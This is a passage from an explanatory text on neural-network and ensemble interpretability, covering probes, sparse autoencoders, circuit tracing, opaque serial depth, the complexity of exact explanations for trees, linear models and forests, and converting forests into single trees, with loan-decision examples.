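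## Reading the layers inside a neural network

The hidden units of a neural network, unlike the base models of a stack, usually have no labels for what they represent. The small loan network is an exception because a person chose its weights. Its first hidden unit counts the good answers beyond the first, and its second counts those beyond the second. In a trained network with thousands of hidden units, people have to work out afterwards what each unit represents, and some units may not represent anything people can name.

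Most attempts to read the layers inside a neural network have been made on language models. These are classifiers too, since they choose the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a fixed list.

### Several concepts in one unit

Suppose three rare facts about applicants help a network to predict repayment: a recent move, a guarantor and self-employment. The network has only two hidden units to record them, and training settles on this code:

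| Applicant | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0 | 0 |
| Recent move | 1 | 0 |
| Guarantor | 0 | 1 |
| Self-employment | 1 | 1 |
| Recent move and guarantor | 1 | 1 |

The next layer can separate the three facts. For these applicants, relu(unit 1 − unit 2) is 1 only for a recent move, relu(unit 2 − unit 1) only for a guarantor, and relu(unit 1 + unit 2 − 1) only for self-employment. But no single fact describes unit 1, because it is active for both recent movers and the self-employed.

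The last row shows the cost of this code. The network treats an applicant who has recently moved and has a guarantor as self-employed. If the facts are rare, such mix-ups are rarer still, so a network can gain by recording more concepts than it has units. Researchers call this superposition. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the hypothesis as

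hidden state = *a*₁**f**₁ + *a*₂**f**₂ + … + *a*ₘ**f**ₘ,

where the hidden state is the list of values in one layer, each **f** is the pattern for one concept, and each *a* is the strength of that concept, which is zero for most inputs. The number of concepts *m* is much larger than the number of units. In the example, the three patterns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If the hypothesis is right, people should look for names for patterns across many units, not for single units.

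### Probing for a known concept

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as self-employment, from a network's hidden states. To train one, people collect the hidden states at one layer for many cases and label each case for that property. A linear probe learns a weight for each hidden unit and predicts the property from the weighted sum. People usually test a probe by measuring its accuracy on new cases.

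*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) recounts that Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio trained a linear classifier, or probe, on every layer of deep image networks and found that the classes became easier to separate with depth. The network's answer is therefore easier to read in later layers, but the probes don't reveal the reasons for it.

High accuracy can also come from the size of a layer. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, generated inputs from two underlying numbers and tried to recover the numbers from a network's hidden values. With about 100 hidden units, a network with random weights did as well as a trained one. The networks differed in the reverse test, which measured how much of the variation in the hidden values the two numbers could explain. With 1,024 units, the numbers explained 99%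 of the variation in a network trained with a penalty on large weights and about 20% in the random one. Six vision networks trained on real images had more structure than a random network, but far less than one whose hidden values mainly represent the probed properties.

Low accuracy is not conclusive either, because a linear probe can miss information that is present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that nonlinear probes have recovered grammatical structure more accurately than linear ones.

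Even a perfect probe may find information that the network does not use. In the loan network, the two hidden units are (1, 0) for an applicant with two good answers and (2, 1) for one with three. A probe that adds the two values and checks whether the total is above 2 identifies every applicant with three good answers. The network's output is the first unit minus the second, so adding 1 to both units for an applicant with two good answers changes the probe's answer but not the decision.

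*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) found the same gap in real networks. Xun tested language models of six sizes at eight points during training, 48 combinations in all. From the first point on, probes identified the target property almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.99. Xun then added the probe's pattern of weights to the hidden state and measured the change in the model's answer. In 43 combinations, the effect was no larger than that of random patterns. In four from early in training, it pushed the answer the wrong way, and in one it worked as expected. Xun tried only the simplest intervention, at a single layer, so more elaborate ones might do better.

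Probing does not measure how much of a network's behaviour it explains. Each probe tests for one property that somebody thought to look for, and everything else remains unexplained.

### Sparse autoencoders: building a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts without a list of them. It takes in a hidden state, converts it into a much longer list of values that are mostly zero, and tries to rebuild the original state from that list. Researchers call the new values latents. (They also call them features, although they are not input features such as income.) Each latent has its own pattern across the hidden units, and training minimises

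squared error of the rebuilt state + λ × sum of the latents' values,

where λ sets the price of using latents. People then name each latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

The penalty matters because the same hidden state can have several explanations. In the superposition example, the state (1, 1) could mean self-employment, which needs one latent, or a recent move and a guarantor, which need two. The penalty favours self-employment. This choice is usually right when the facts are rare, but it mislabels the applicant in the last row.

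Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTab*, applied this method to ordinary tables of data. They trained a network, fitted a sparse autoencoder to its last hidden layer, and retrained the output layer so that each prediction is a weighted sum of latents. To name a latent, a program looked for a short rule that describes the cases that activate it strongly. The scores below are macro F1, which averages the accuracy on each class in a way that penalises both missed cases and false alarms (1 is perfect):

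| Dataset | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Ordinary network | Network with named latents | Active latents per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.693 | 0.700 | 19 |
| Spam | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.945 | 0.948 | 3.3 |
| Census income | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.795 | 28.7 |
| Hand gestures | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.632 | 0.634 | 32 |
| Forest cover | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.870 | 0.878 | 115 |

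The latents did not reduce accuracy, and the network clearly beat both readable models on the last two datasets. On the credit data it only matched logistic regression, and explaining one decision takes about 19 rules with three conditions each.

The rules describe the latents only partly, although Elhadri and colleagues call the model fully interpretable. In the spam model, which has five latents, the rules cover 31% to 56% of the emails that strongly activate a latent. One rule in the census model covers 24% of the people who strongly activate its latent. Some latents have no rule, although the model still uses them. A reader therefore sees conditions sufficient to activate a latent, but often not the ones that activated it in a particular case.

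### How well the dictionaries hold up

Nobody knows the true concepts in a real network, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial hidden states from 3,200 known patterns across 100 values. About 20 patterns were active at a time, and some patterns were much more common than others. Four kinds of sparse autoencoder explained 71% of the variation in the hidden states. Three recovered only 7–9% of the patterns, and the best recovered 43%. They found mostly the common patterns. If the same happens in a lending network, unusual facts about an applicant would be the least likely to have a latent.

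The researchers also trained autoencoders on two language models while keeping part of each autoencoder random or nearly random. These scored 0.87 on how well automatic descriptions fit their latents, while fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90. The respective scores were 0.69 and 0.72 for picking out known concepts, and 0.73 and 0.72 for changing specific facts in the model's answers. Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own concepts.

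Latents also vary between training runs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a finding that only about 30% of them reappear when researchers retrain the same autoencoder from a different random start. A single decision tree is similarly unstable, but its questions still determine its own decisions, whereas an autoencoder's instability casts doubt on whether its latents belong to the network at all.

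Simple probes often work better than sparse autoencoders when people already know what they are looking for. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests, and that the team was giving basic research on the autoencoders a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found no consistent gain from adding them to simpler methods.

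A newer method describes hidden states in English instead of with a dictionary. In a natural language autoencoder, one copy of a language model turns a hidden state into a written description, and another copy turns the description back into a hidden state (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that these descriptions preserve 60–80% of the variation in the hidden states of the largest models, though training does not explicitly reward them for being faithful. Activation oracles are language models that answer questions about a hidden state. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists made-up and vague answers among the main problems with these oracles.

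### Circuit tracing: following the steps

Naming the values in one layer does not explain how the network computed them. Researchers use circuit tracing to try to connect named values across layers into a chain of steps. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed a widely used version in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

Each layer of a language model typically has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a block of ordinary hidden units. A second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, is trained to imitate all of these blocks using latents that are mostly zero. Each latent gets its input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Replacing the blocks with the transcoder gives a replacement model.

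The replacement model only roughly copies the original. For an 18-layer language model, the replacement built from the largest transcoder, which had 10 million latents, chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. To study one prompt, the researchers therefore add the difference between the two models back as error terms, so that the output matches exactly, and fix the attention part at the values it had on that prompt. The resulting graph shows how much each active latent, input token and error term contributes to the later latents and the output.

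One prompt contained the invented name "National Digital Analytics Group", followed by an opening bracket and the letter N. The model completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph connected latents for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to latents for producing their first letters, which connected to the output.

Because the error terms force the output to match, Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of the graph avoids them, using two scores. The completeness score, which is the average share of each step's input that does not come from error terms, was 0.80. The replacement score, which is the share of the total influence on the output that can be traced back to the input tokens, was 0.61. The replacement score is lower because the gaps compound with each step along a path. For example, if each step is 80% complete, two steps in a row are only 64% complete.

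In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) improved the training method and tested it on Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 36 layers. Their replacement score was 0.617, so error terms account for about 38% of the influence on the output. The transcoder left 27% of the variation in the blocks' outputs unexplained and did worst in the middle layers. With the same number of active latents in every layer, the unexplained share was 5–12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last. The scores for the two models are not directly comparable, but neither method accounts for much more than 60% of the influence.

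The graphs also don't show how the attention layers select which information to move. When a model picked 1945 from three possible end dates for the Second World War, the graph traced its answer, "B", to a latent on the correct option but did not show how the model had identified that option. Even simplified graphs often have hundreds of latents and tens of thousands of connections.

The names can also be wrong. In a study of how a model adds two-digit numbers, Ameisen and colleagues took one latent to mean that the sum ends in 5. They then checked it on every possible sum and found that it responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Few subjects other than arithmetic allow such a complete check.

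### When the steps are not the network's own

A replacement model can match a network's values but compute them differently. Ameisen and colleagues checked for this by changing latents and comparing the effects in the original model with those in the graph. The graph's estimate of how strongly one latent affects another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching off the first. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but much worse after many layers.

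*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a small network whose steps are known. The network checks whether two inputs differ and whether two others differ, then whether both answers are yes. The transcoder reproduced every output but computed the final answer directly from the inputs, leaving out the second step. This happens because training penalizes each active latent, and a latent that is already active can contribute to later layers with little added penalty. The explanation therefore looked shallower than the network, and a reader would not have known that the intermediate answers mattered.

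In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) look for a circuit inside the network instead of building a separate replacement. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts that gives nearly the same output when the other parts are held fixed. Many methods check a circuit on a sample of inputs. On standard image classifiers, they found that tiny changes to the inputs could make such circuits disagree with the network, whereas their own method proves agreement over a whole range of inputs. Finding the smallest circuit can be computationally hard.

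Even a proven circuit may not be the only one. In one of their examples, a network has two yes/no inputs, and its output always equals the second. One part copies the second input, and this part alone is a valid circuit. Another part copies the first input, and a third computes whether the two inputs differ. Together, these last two parts also determine the second input, so they form another valid circuit that explains the output differently. A circuit also shows which parts are enough to produce the output, but doesn't label what they compute.

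### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure called opaque serial depth, the longest chain of elementary operations a network performs between points that a person can read. The number of layers does not show this length. Each operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function such as ReLU to one number. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step, so adding four numbers takes two steps, one to add them in pairs and one to add the two sums.

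Their example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output:

| Layer | Multiply by weights | Add the products | Apply ReLU | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | | | | **9** |

The first hidden layer requires no summing because each unit has only one input. Doubling the width of the hidden layers would add only two steps, one for each of the two sums, while another hidden layer of four units would add four.

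Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimated the depth of Google's Gemma 3 language models, counting the input and output tokens as readable and everything between them as opaque. They define depth as the length of the shortest chain of steps that any reasonably sized computation of the same function would need. Nobody knows how to find that in general, so they counted the steps in one particular way of doing the calculation. By hand, they calculated upper bounds of 4,490 for the version with one billion parameters and 11,662 for the version with 27 billion. Their automatic program, which misses some shortcuts, gave 5,728 and 14,856.

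The result also depends on what counts as readable. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If people can read that text, each token is a stopping point, so the depth is that of producing one token. If a model passed hidden states from step to step instead, the depth would grow with the number of steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest counting a point as readable if people can use it to answer questions about the model's reasoning, but acknowledge that this needs judgement.

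Latents could in principle make a hidden layer readable. A readable layer in the middle of a network would roughly halve the opaque depth. In Zhuo and colleagues' model, though, the latents explained the middle layers worst.

### Applying the measure to stacks and trees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not discuss stacks or trees, so the calculations here apply their definition and are not published results. Suppose a lender has three base models, each a network like the one in the table, and a linear meta-learner. The meta-learner multiplies the three estimates by weights (one step), adds the products and a constant (two steps) and applies a threshold (one step), which adds four steps to the base models' nine. If the base models' estimates do not count as readable, the stack has an opaque serial depth of 13. If they do, the longest opaque stretch is nine steps, and further levels of the same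 kind would not lengthen it.

It is less clear whether the estimates should count. They have names but do not show which facts about the applicant led to them, so they only partly pass the test of answering questions about the reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say something similar about their own measure, that a readable point is a snapshot of the computation rather than an explanation of it.

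Opaque serial depth measures how long a computation runs without producing anything a person can read. A single decision tree has a very low opaque serial depth however many questions it asks, because a person can read the answer to each one. A forest's is also low. If each tree's vote is readable, adding 500 votes takes nine steps, and adding 5,000 takes 13. But a person who wants to know why the forest refused an applicant has ten times as many paths to read in the larger forest. Opaque serial depth hardly changes with the number of parts a person would have to take in at once.

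## How hard exact explanations are to compute

Unlike opaque serial depth, the amount of computation needed to answer an exact question about a model's decision depends strongly on how many parts the model has. Barceló and colleagues call one class of models more interpretable than another if such questions take less computation to answer. Exact answers are derived from the model itself, whereas LIME and KernelSHAP estimate theirs from samples.

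### Five questions and how to grade them

The questions are easy to state for the loan rule and the applicant (yes, yes, no):

| Question | Answer for this applicant |
|---|---|
| Checking a sufficient reason: do these features fix the decision? | Income and debt do; income and payment record do not |
| Smallest sufficient reason: how few features can fix it? | Two |
| Minimum change: how few changes can flip it? | One |
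| Counting completions: if only some features are known, what share of possible applicants gets the same decision? | With only the steady income known, three out of four |
| Shapley value: how much credit for the decision does a feature get? | +1/3 for income |

With three yes/no features, a program can try all eight possible applicants. Each additional feature doubles the number, so 50 features allow about 10¹⁵. The theoretical question is whether a faster method exists.

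A problem is tractable if the time to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square. The input here includes the model, so the time allowed grows with the size of the tree or network.

A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly. Minimum change is in NP because a computer can check that two changes flip a decision by running the model on the changed applicant, although finding that applicant may take a very long time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. A fast method for one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and researchers widely believe that no such method exists.

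For problems in the class coNP, every "no" answer has a proof that can be checked quickly. One counterexample shows that income and payment record do not determine the decision, but confirming that income and debt do can mean ruling out every possible counterexample. Finding the smallest sufficient reason combines both difficulties, since a program must search for a set of features and then rule out every exception to it. This puts the problem in the class Σ₂ᵖ, which researchers believe is harder than NP. They believe #P, the class of problems of counting solutions, is harder still.

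These classes also matter to an applicant. Someone told that a lower debt would have led to approval can test this by reapplying with less debt, but there is no such test for the claim that high debt and a blemished record were enough for the refusal.

### The grades for each kind of model

Barceló and colleagues graded trees, linear models and neural networks. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) did the same for ensembles that vote with equal or unequal weights, including random forests and boosted trees. The Shapley values in the table are for the decision and assume independent features.

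| Question | Single tree | Linear model | Vote of trees or of linear models | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Minimum change | Fast | Fast | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count completions | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
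| Shapley value | Fast | #P-complete | #P-hard | #P-hard |

Exact explanations are usually easy to compute for decision trees because every possible applicant follows exactly one path. To count approvals, a program adds up the shares of applicants on the approving paths, which are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 in the six-leaf loan tree. The exception is the smallest sufficient reason, which is hard to find. Dropping conditions from a path one at a time quickly gives a reason that needs all its remaining conditions, but dropping them in a different order might have left a shorter one.

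For linear models, sorting the features by contribution answers the first three questions. Suppose a lender gives 4 points for steady income, 3 for low debt, 2 for a clean record and 1 for a long tenancy, and approves anyone with at least 5 points. An applicant who has everything but a clean record scores 8. The two largest contributions are enough for approval even if everything else is bad. The largest alone is not, so income and debt are a smallest sufficient reason. Removing the largest contribution leaves 4 points, so one change flips the decision.

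Counting is harder, because many combinations of points can pass the threshold. With small whole-number points, a program can tally how many applicants reach each possible total, which shows that nine of the 16 pass. The tally no longer saves work if the weights have so many digits that almost every applicant has a different total. Even then, Barceló and colleagues show that a program can quickly estimate a linear model's count as closely as desired, which is not possible for neural networks in general.

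Neither trees nor linear models therefore win overall. Linear models are easier for the smallest sufficient reason, and trees are easier for counting.

### Why voting makes the questions hard

The column for voting ensembles nearly matches the one for neural networks, although a vote only adds up simple decisions. Bassan and colleagues explain this by showing that a vote can express any rule of the form "approve anyone who meets every condition on at least one of these lists".

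The loan rule has three such lists: income and debt, income and record, and debt and record. The forest built from them has one tree for each list, which approves only the applicants who meet that list. It also has trees that approve everyone, one fewer than the number of lists, for a total of five trees. The applicant (yes, yes, no) gets one vote from the first tree and two from the trees that always approve, which is a majority. An applicant with one good answer gets only the two automatic votes and is refused.

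Now suppose a rule has hundreds of lists with three conditions each, and we want to know whether the forest ever refuses anyone. A program must find an applicant who fails at least one condition in every list, but failing a condition in one list may mean satisfying a condition in another. This is 3-SAT, a standard example of an NP-complete problem. Answering the explanation questions also requires solving this problem, because if a forest approves everyone, no features are needed to fix the decision and no change can flip it. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) traces many of its hardness results to the same question, whether a model gives every input the same class.

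The trees in this construction use at most three questions each, so keeping trees small does not make a forest easy to explain. Ordyniak and colleagues need only two questions per tree. Their forest encodes the problem of finding a group of *k* people who all know each other. Each feature records whether a person is in the group. Each member adds one yes vote, and each pair of members who don't know each other adds more no votes than the whole group can add yes votes. The forest therefore outputs yes only for groups of at least *k* people who all know each other.

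When each tree asks only one question about a yes/no feature, the ensemble's vote is a weighted count of the answers, which makes it a linear model. Its weights are numbers of trees, so they are small enough for the tally method, and all five explanation questions can be answered quickly. The difficulty begins when trees ask a second question, which lets the effect of one feature depend on another.

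### A few trees can merge into one

Reducing the number of trees makes exact explanations easier to compute. Ordyniak and colleagues merge a forest into a single tree by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third tree to every leaf of the result, and so on. Each final leaf corresponds to one leaf from every original tree and takes the majority class of those leaves. The merged tree makes the same decisions as the forest, so the fast methods for single trees apply to it.

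Merging *k* trees of *m* leaves each produces a tree with at most *m*ᵏ leaves. If each tree has eight leaves, the limit is 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 for three trees, about a billion for ten, and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 100. In the forest of three one-question trees, the merged tree has eight leaves, one for each possible applicant.

The number of trees matters far more than their size because it is the exponent. Doubling every tree's leaves raises the limit by a factor of eight for three trees, but by a factor of about 10³⁰ for 100 trees. Bassan and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption, that no method can keep the number of trees out of the exponent altogether. If the number of trees is fixed, four of the five questions are tractable. Finding the smallest sufficient reason remains hard because it is already hard for one tree.

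They conclude that ensembles with a few deep trees are better for computing explanations than ensembles with many shallow ones. An important exception is ensembles of one-question trees, which are the shallowest of all but can be collapsed into one readable curve per feature.

### Two linear models are enough

Linear models lose their advantages much sooner, when as few as two are combined. Suppose six features are worth 8, 14, 19, 23, 31 and 40 points. One linear model approves applicants with more than 62 points, the other approves those with fewer than 62, and one approval is enough. The pair then refuses only applicants with exactly 62 points, such as someone with the features worth 8, 23 and 31. To find out whether the pair ever refuses anyone, a program must determine whether some of the six values add up to exactly 62. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete in general.

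Bassan and colleagues use this problem to show that checking a sufficient reason and finding the minimum change are hard even with two linear models. Their proof that finding the smallest sufficient reason is Σ₂ᵖ-hard uses five linear models.

These results depend on weights with many digits. If two scorecards each give whole-number points between 0 and 100 for 20 yes/no features, no total exceeds 2,000, so there are at most about four million possible pairs of totals, which a program can tally in seconds. Real scorecards often have small whole-number points, so two of them are probably much easier to explain than the theorem suggests.

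The theorems also cover many stacks. Bassan and colleagues point out that the hardness carries over whenever the meta-learner takes the base models' decisions as input and is of a type that can represent a majority vote, as linear models, decision trees and neural networks can. A stack that mixes model types is at least as hard to explain as its hardest part, so two linear models among the base models are enough to make exact explanations hard to compute. The results also extend to ensembles that average probabilities instead of votes.

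This result concerns families of stacks, so a particular stack may still be easy to explain. If the meta-learner always outputs the prediction of one decision tree, the stack is as easy to explain as that tree. If linear base models pass their raw scores to a linear meta-learner, the whole stack reduces to one linear model.

A stack of neural networks gets the same grades as a single network, because one larger network can contain all the base networks and compute their vote in its last layer. Likewise, a stack that combines boosted trees with a network, like Pratama and Tseng's credit stack, already has base models in the hard columns.

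### Why TreeSHAP is fast anyway

The table lists Shapley values for a tree ensemble's decision as #P-hard. TreeSHAP computes them for the ensemble's score instead, which takes a fraction of a second for a thousand trees.

TreeSHAP adds up the Shapley values of the individual trees, which no longer works once a threshold turns the score into a decision, and there is probably no other fast method. The Shapley values of a decision add up to the decision minus the average decision, so anyone who has them can work out the average. For (yes, yes, no), they are 1/3, 1/3 and −1/6, which add up to 1/2. The decision is 1, so the average is 1/2, and half of all possible applicants get the loan. A fast method for computing these values would therefore also be a fast method for counting approvals, and counting approvals is #P-complete for a forest.

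For linear models too, Shapley values are easy to compute when the model predicts a number and hard when it outputs a class.

Working with the score does not make sufficient reasons easy to compute, though. To confirm that some features guarantee approval, a program needs the lowest score that the other features could produce. It can't add up each tree's lowest output, because the trees may not be able to reach those outputs together. For example, if one tree gives a point for steady income and another gives a point for the lack of it, each can output 0, but their sum is always 1. TreeSHAP avoids this problem because it relies on averages, which can be added across trees even when the trees conflict.

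### Depth against width

The main table does not separate shallow neural networks from deep ones, because the questions are already hard for networks with only a few layers. Barceló and colleagues therefore use a finer scale to measure how hard it is to find the minimum change, assuming that the number of changed features is small. Each numbered level of the scale corresponds to circuits of a certain depth built from majority votes.

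They prove that for networks with 3*t* + 3 layers, the difficulty is at least level *t* and at most level 3*t* + 7. With *t* = 1, this places networks with six layers somewhere between levels 1 and 10. A deeper network is guaranteed to be harder if it is at level 11 or above, which the formula ensures at 3 × 11 + 3 = 36 layers. In general, networks with 3*t* + 3 layers are strictly easier to explain than networks with 9*t* + 27, but this does not establish whether networks with 12 layers are harder than networks with six.

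The result assumes that each level of the scale is harder than the one before, which researchers believe but have not proved. It also assumes that the weights have few digits, with the number of digits allowed growing only as the logarithm of the number of units.

The difference may matter little in practice when changing a few features is enough. A program can always try changing each feature alone, then each pair, and so on. With 30 yes/no features, trying all changes of up to three features takes 4,525 runs of the network, and the network's depth affects only the time per run.

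Marzouk and colleagues studied Shapley values for binarised networks, in which every weight and hidden value is +1 or −1. Computing exact values is hard even with a single hidden layer, but it becomes tractable when the width (the number of units per layer) is limited.

Exact explanations are hard to compute even for a network with one wide hidden layer, because each hidden unit can check one condition of a 3-SAT problem and the output unit can check whether all of them hold. The hidden units act much like the trees in a vote of tiny trees.

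Exact explanations are easier to compute for narrow networks because a program can read the features one at a time and keep a running count of matching inputs for each unit in the first layer. If a unit switches on when *R* of its inputs match, its count never needs to go above *R*, so *W* units have roughly *R*ᵂ combinations of counts. This number grows exponentially with width, from about 1,000 for three units to about 10³⁰ for 30 units when *R* = 10. Depth adds only a modest amount of work because, after the last feature, the program knows which units are on, and further layers only turn one short pattern of +1s and −1s into another.

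The two papers are compatible. Barceló and colleagues let the width grow freely and find that many more layers make the minimum change harder to compute. Marzouk and colleagues find that Shapley values are hard to compute for wide networks and tractable for narrow ones, whatever the depth. Depth thus seems to add difficulty mainly when the layers are wide, just as long paths make explanations hard mainly when there are many trees. Most trained networks have hundreds or thousands of units per layer, so the tractable case does not cover them. That case also requires the restricted weights, because exact Shapley values are hard to compute even for a single unit with arbitrary weights.

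### How long the exact tools take

Hardness results describe the worst-case models of each kind, so run times on trained models can be much shorter. Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, turn a forest into one logical formula per class in two stages.

The first stage uses a sorting network, which is a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list in order. Each comparison takes two formulas and outputs "one or the other" and "both". For the three one-question loan trees, the first comparison produces "income or debt" and "income and debt". Two more comparisons bring in the payment record, and the middle output is

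(income or debt) and ((income and debt) or record).

This is the "two of three" rule. For forests of up to 100 trees with at most four questions per path, this stage took at most 7.11 seconds. With 1,000 trees, the slowest forest took 324 seconds.

These formulas are exact and compact, but explanation questions about them can still be hard. The second stage therefore turns them into decision graphs, which are like decision trees except that branches can rejoin. A program can then work out all the sufficient reasons for a decision that cannot be shortened, as well as the minimum change. These are some of the results, with all times in seconds:

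| Dataset | Features | Trees | Time to build the graphs for one class | Sufficient reasons per decision | Time to list them | Minimum change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irises | 4 | 100 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 0.0001 | 1.00 |
| Thyroid disease | 21 | 100 | 2,228 | 3.5 | 0.03 | 1.25 |
| Wine | 13 | 25 | 3,155 | 40 | 1.3 | 1.41 |
| Waveforms | 21 | 9 | 156 | 45 | 0.7 | 1.28 |
| Radar signals (ionosphere) | 34 | 16 | 455 | 761 | 77 | 1.73 |

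The last four columns are averages. The 100 iris trees took less time than the nine waveform trees, although their limit of *m*ᵏ leaves is vastly larger. The iris trees all test the same four measurements, so most combinations of their leaves require contradictory values that no flower can have. One forest of 100 trees, trained on an artificial dataset with ten yes/no features, shrank from 2,904 nodes to graphs of about 22 nodes in half a second.

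Still, the method handled 50 or more trees on only 12 of the 19 datasets, and no path had more than four questions. An ordinary random forest has hundreds of fully grown trees, which could be far more than the method can handle. But the slow stage runs only once per model, so a lender could spend an hour on it and then explain each refusal in a fraction of a second.

Another approach, which doesn't use graphs, translates the forest into a formula with helper variables and passes each question to a SAT solver, a general program for solving logical puzzles. According to Ji and Darwiche, such tools handle the most trees, but they usually look for one explanation at a time. The similar tools that Bassan and colleagues list for boosted trees use solvers that can also handle weighted sums.

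For neural networks, the tools rely on verifiers, programs that try to prove that no input in a given range changes the output. To shorten a reason, a tool can run the verifier once for each feature, which takes 784 runs for an image of 28 by 28 pixels. Some tools, including VeriX, keep the task manageable by considering only inputs close to the original. Their explanations have a weaker guarantee than a sufficient reason. If the lender's tool only considered incomes within 5% of the applicant's, the reason it gave could fail for someone who earned half as much.

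### Computing an answer and understanding a model

This measure reflects how much work a computer must do, which is different from how well a person understands a model. Barceló and colleagues accept this. They do not claim to have the right definition of interpretability, and they describe their work as a comparison between a formal measure and common opinion. They also note that their analysis covers only worst cases and single decisions, and that the ranking of models depends on which questions one picks.

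The decision tree for the 21-feature version of the loan rule has 705,432 leaves, but four of the five questions count as fast to answer for it because the allowed time grows with the size of the tree. The network with one hidden unit that computes the same rule is far easier to read, but it belongs to a class of models for which all five questions are hard to answer.

An exact explanation that is quick to compute can also leave a person with little understanding. In the radar data, an average decision had 761 sufficient reasons, all correct, and none could be shortened. A lender whose forest behaved like this could give two applicants with identical records entirely different reasons for the same refusal, and both would be true. Someone would have to choose which reason to give, and the theorems provide no basis for that choice.

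The measure is more informative for an applicant who needs one correct reason than for someone who wants to understand the whole model. If that reason is hard to compute exactly, the lender may have to fall back on an estimate. This matters least for finding the minimum change that would flip a decision. In all 19 datasets, the average number of changes needed was below two, so trying each feature alone and then each pair would often find the answer, even for a model too complicated for the exact tools.

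## Replacing an ensemble or a network with a small readable model

A lender whose forest is too hard to explain could replace it with a model that people can read. The replacement can make the same decisions as the forest in every case or only in most cases.

### One tree with the same decisions as a forest

In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) look for the smallest single tree that matches a given forest on every possible input. They first list every cut-off the forest uses. These cut-offs divide the possible inputs into boxes, and the forest's decision is the same throughout each box. The forest of three one-question loan trees gives eight boxes, one for each combination of answers.

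A program then works out how many questions each block of neighbouring boxes needs. A block needs none if the forest makes the same decision in all its boxes. Otherwise the program tries every cut through the block, counting one question for the cut plus the larger of the numbers needed on the two sides. In the loan example, everyone with a steady income and low debt gets the loan, so that block needs no questions. The block with a steady income and high debt needs one, about the payment record. The block of all applicants with a steady income therefore needs two, and the whole set needs three. The result is the six-leaf tree from the earlier sections.

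Finding the smallest tree is NP-hard, and so is checking that a proposed tree matches the forest everywhere. Vidal and colleagues still solved the problem for forests of ten trees with at most three questions per path. These are averages over ten runs:

| Dataset | Leaves in the forest | Leaves in the exact tree | Leaves after pruning | Accuracy of the forest | Accuracy after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
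| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 36 | 95.3% | 94.6% |
| COMPAS | 47 | 120 | 31 | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| FICO credit | 47 | 71 | 16 | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| Pulsars | 43 | 20 | 13 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Diabetes | 54 | 460 | 79 | 74.6% | 75.0% |
| Seeds | 56 | 451 | 22 | 79.0% | 79.0% |

The exact trees had 567 leaves on average, far fewer than the billion or so that merging ten such trees could produce in the worst case. A tree with 567 leaves is still too large to read as a whole, but the longest path averaged only about nine questions, so a person could follow any single decision.

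Many of the leaves cover inputs that never occur, such as a pregnant man, because an exact tree has to reproduce the forest's decisions for these inputs too. Vidal and colleagues therefore pruned every question that had no training cases on one side, which cut the average to 33 leaves. The pruned tree still agrees with the forest on all the training cases, but it may disagree on new ones.

Finding the shallowest tree took seven seconds on average, but the time grew exponentially with the number of features. A faster version took 0.28 seconds and still guarantees a perfect match, but not the smallest tree, and its trees were 23% deeper. Ordinary forests have hundreds of fully grown trees and many more cut-offs. Vu and Watson (2026), in *Minimax Rates and Spectral Distillation for Tree Ensembles*, note that exact conversion of a large forest quickly becomes infeasible as the number of features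 grows.

### Writing a network as a tree

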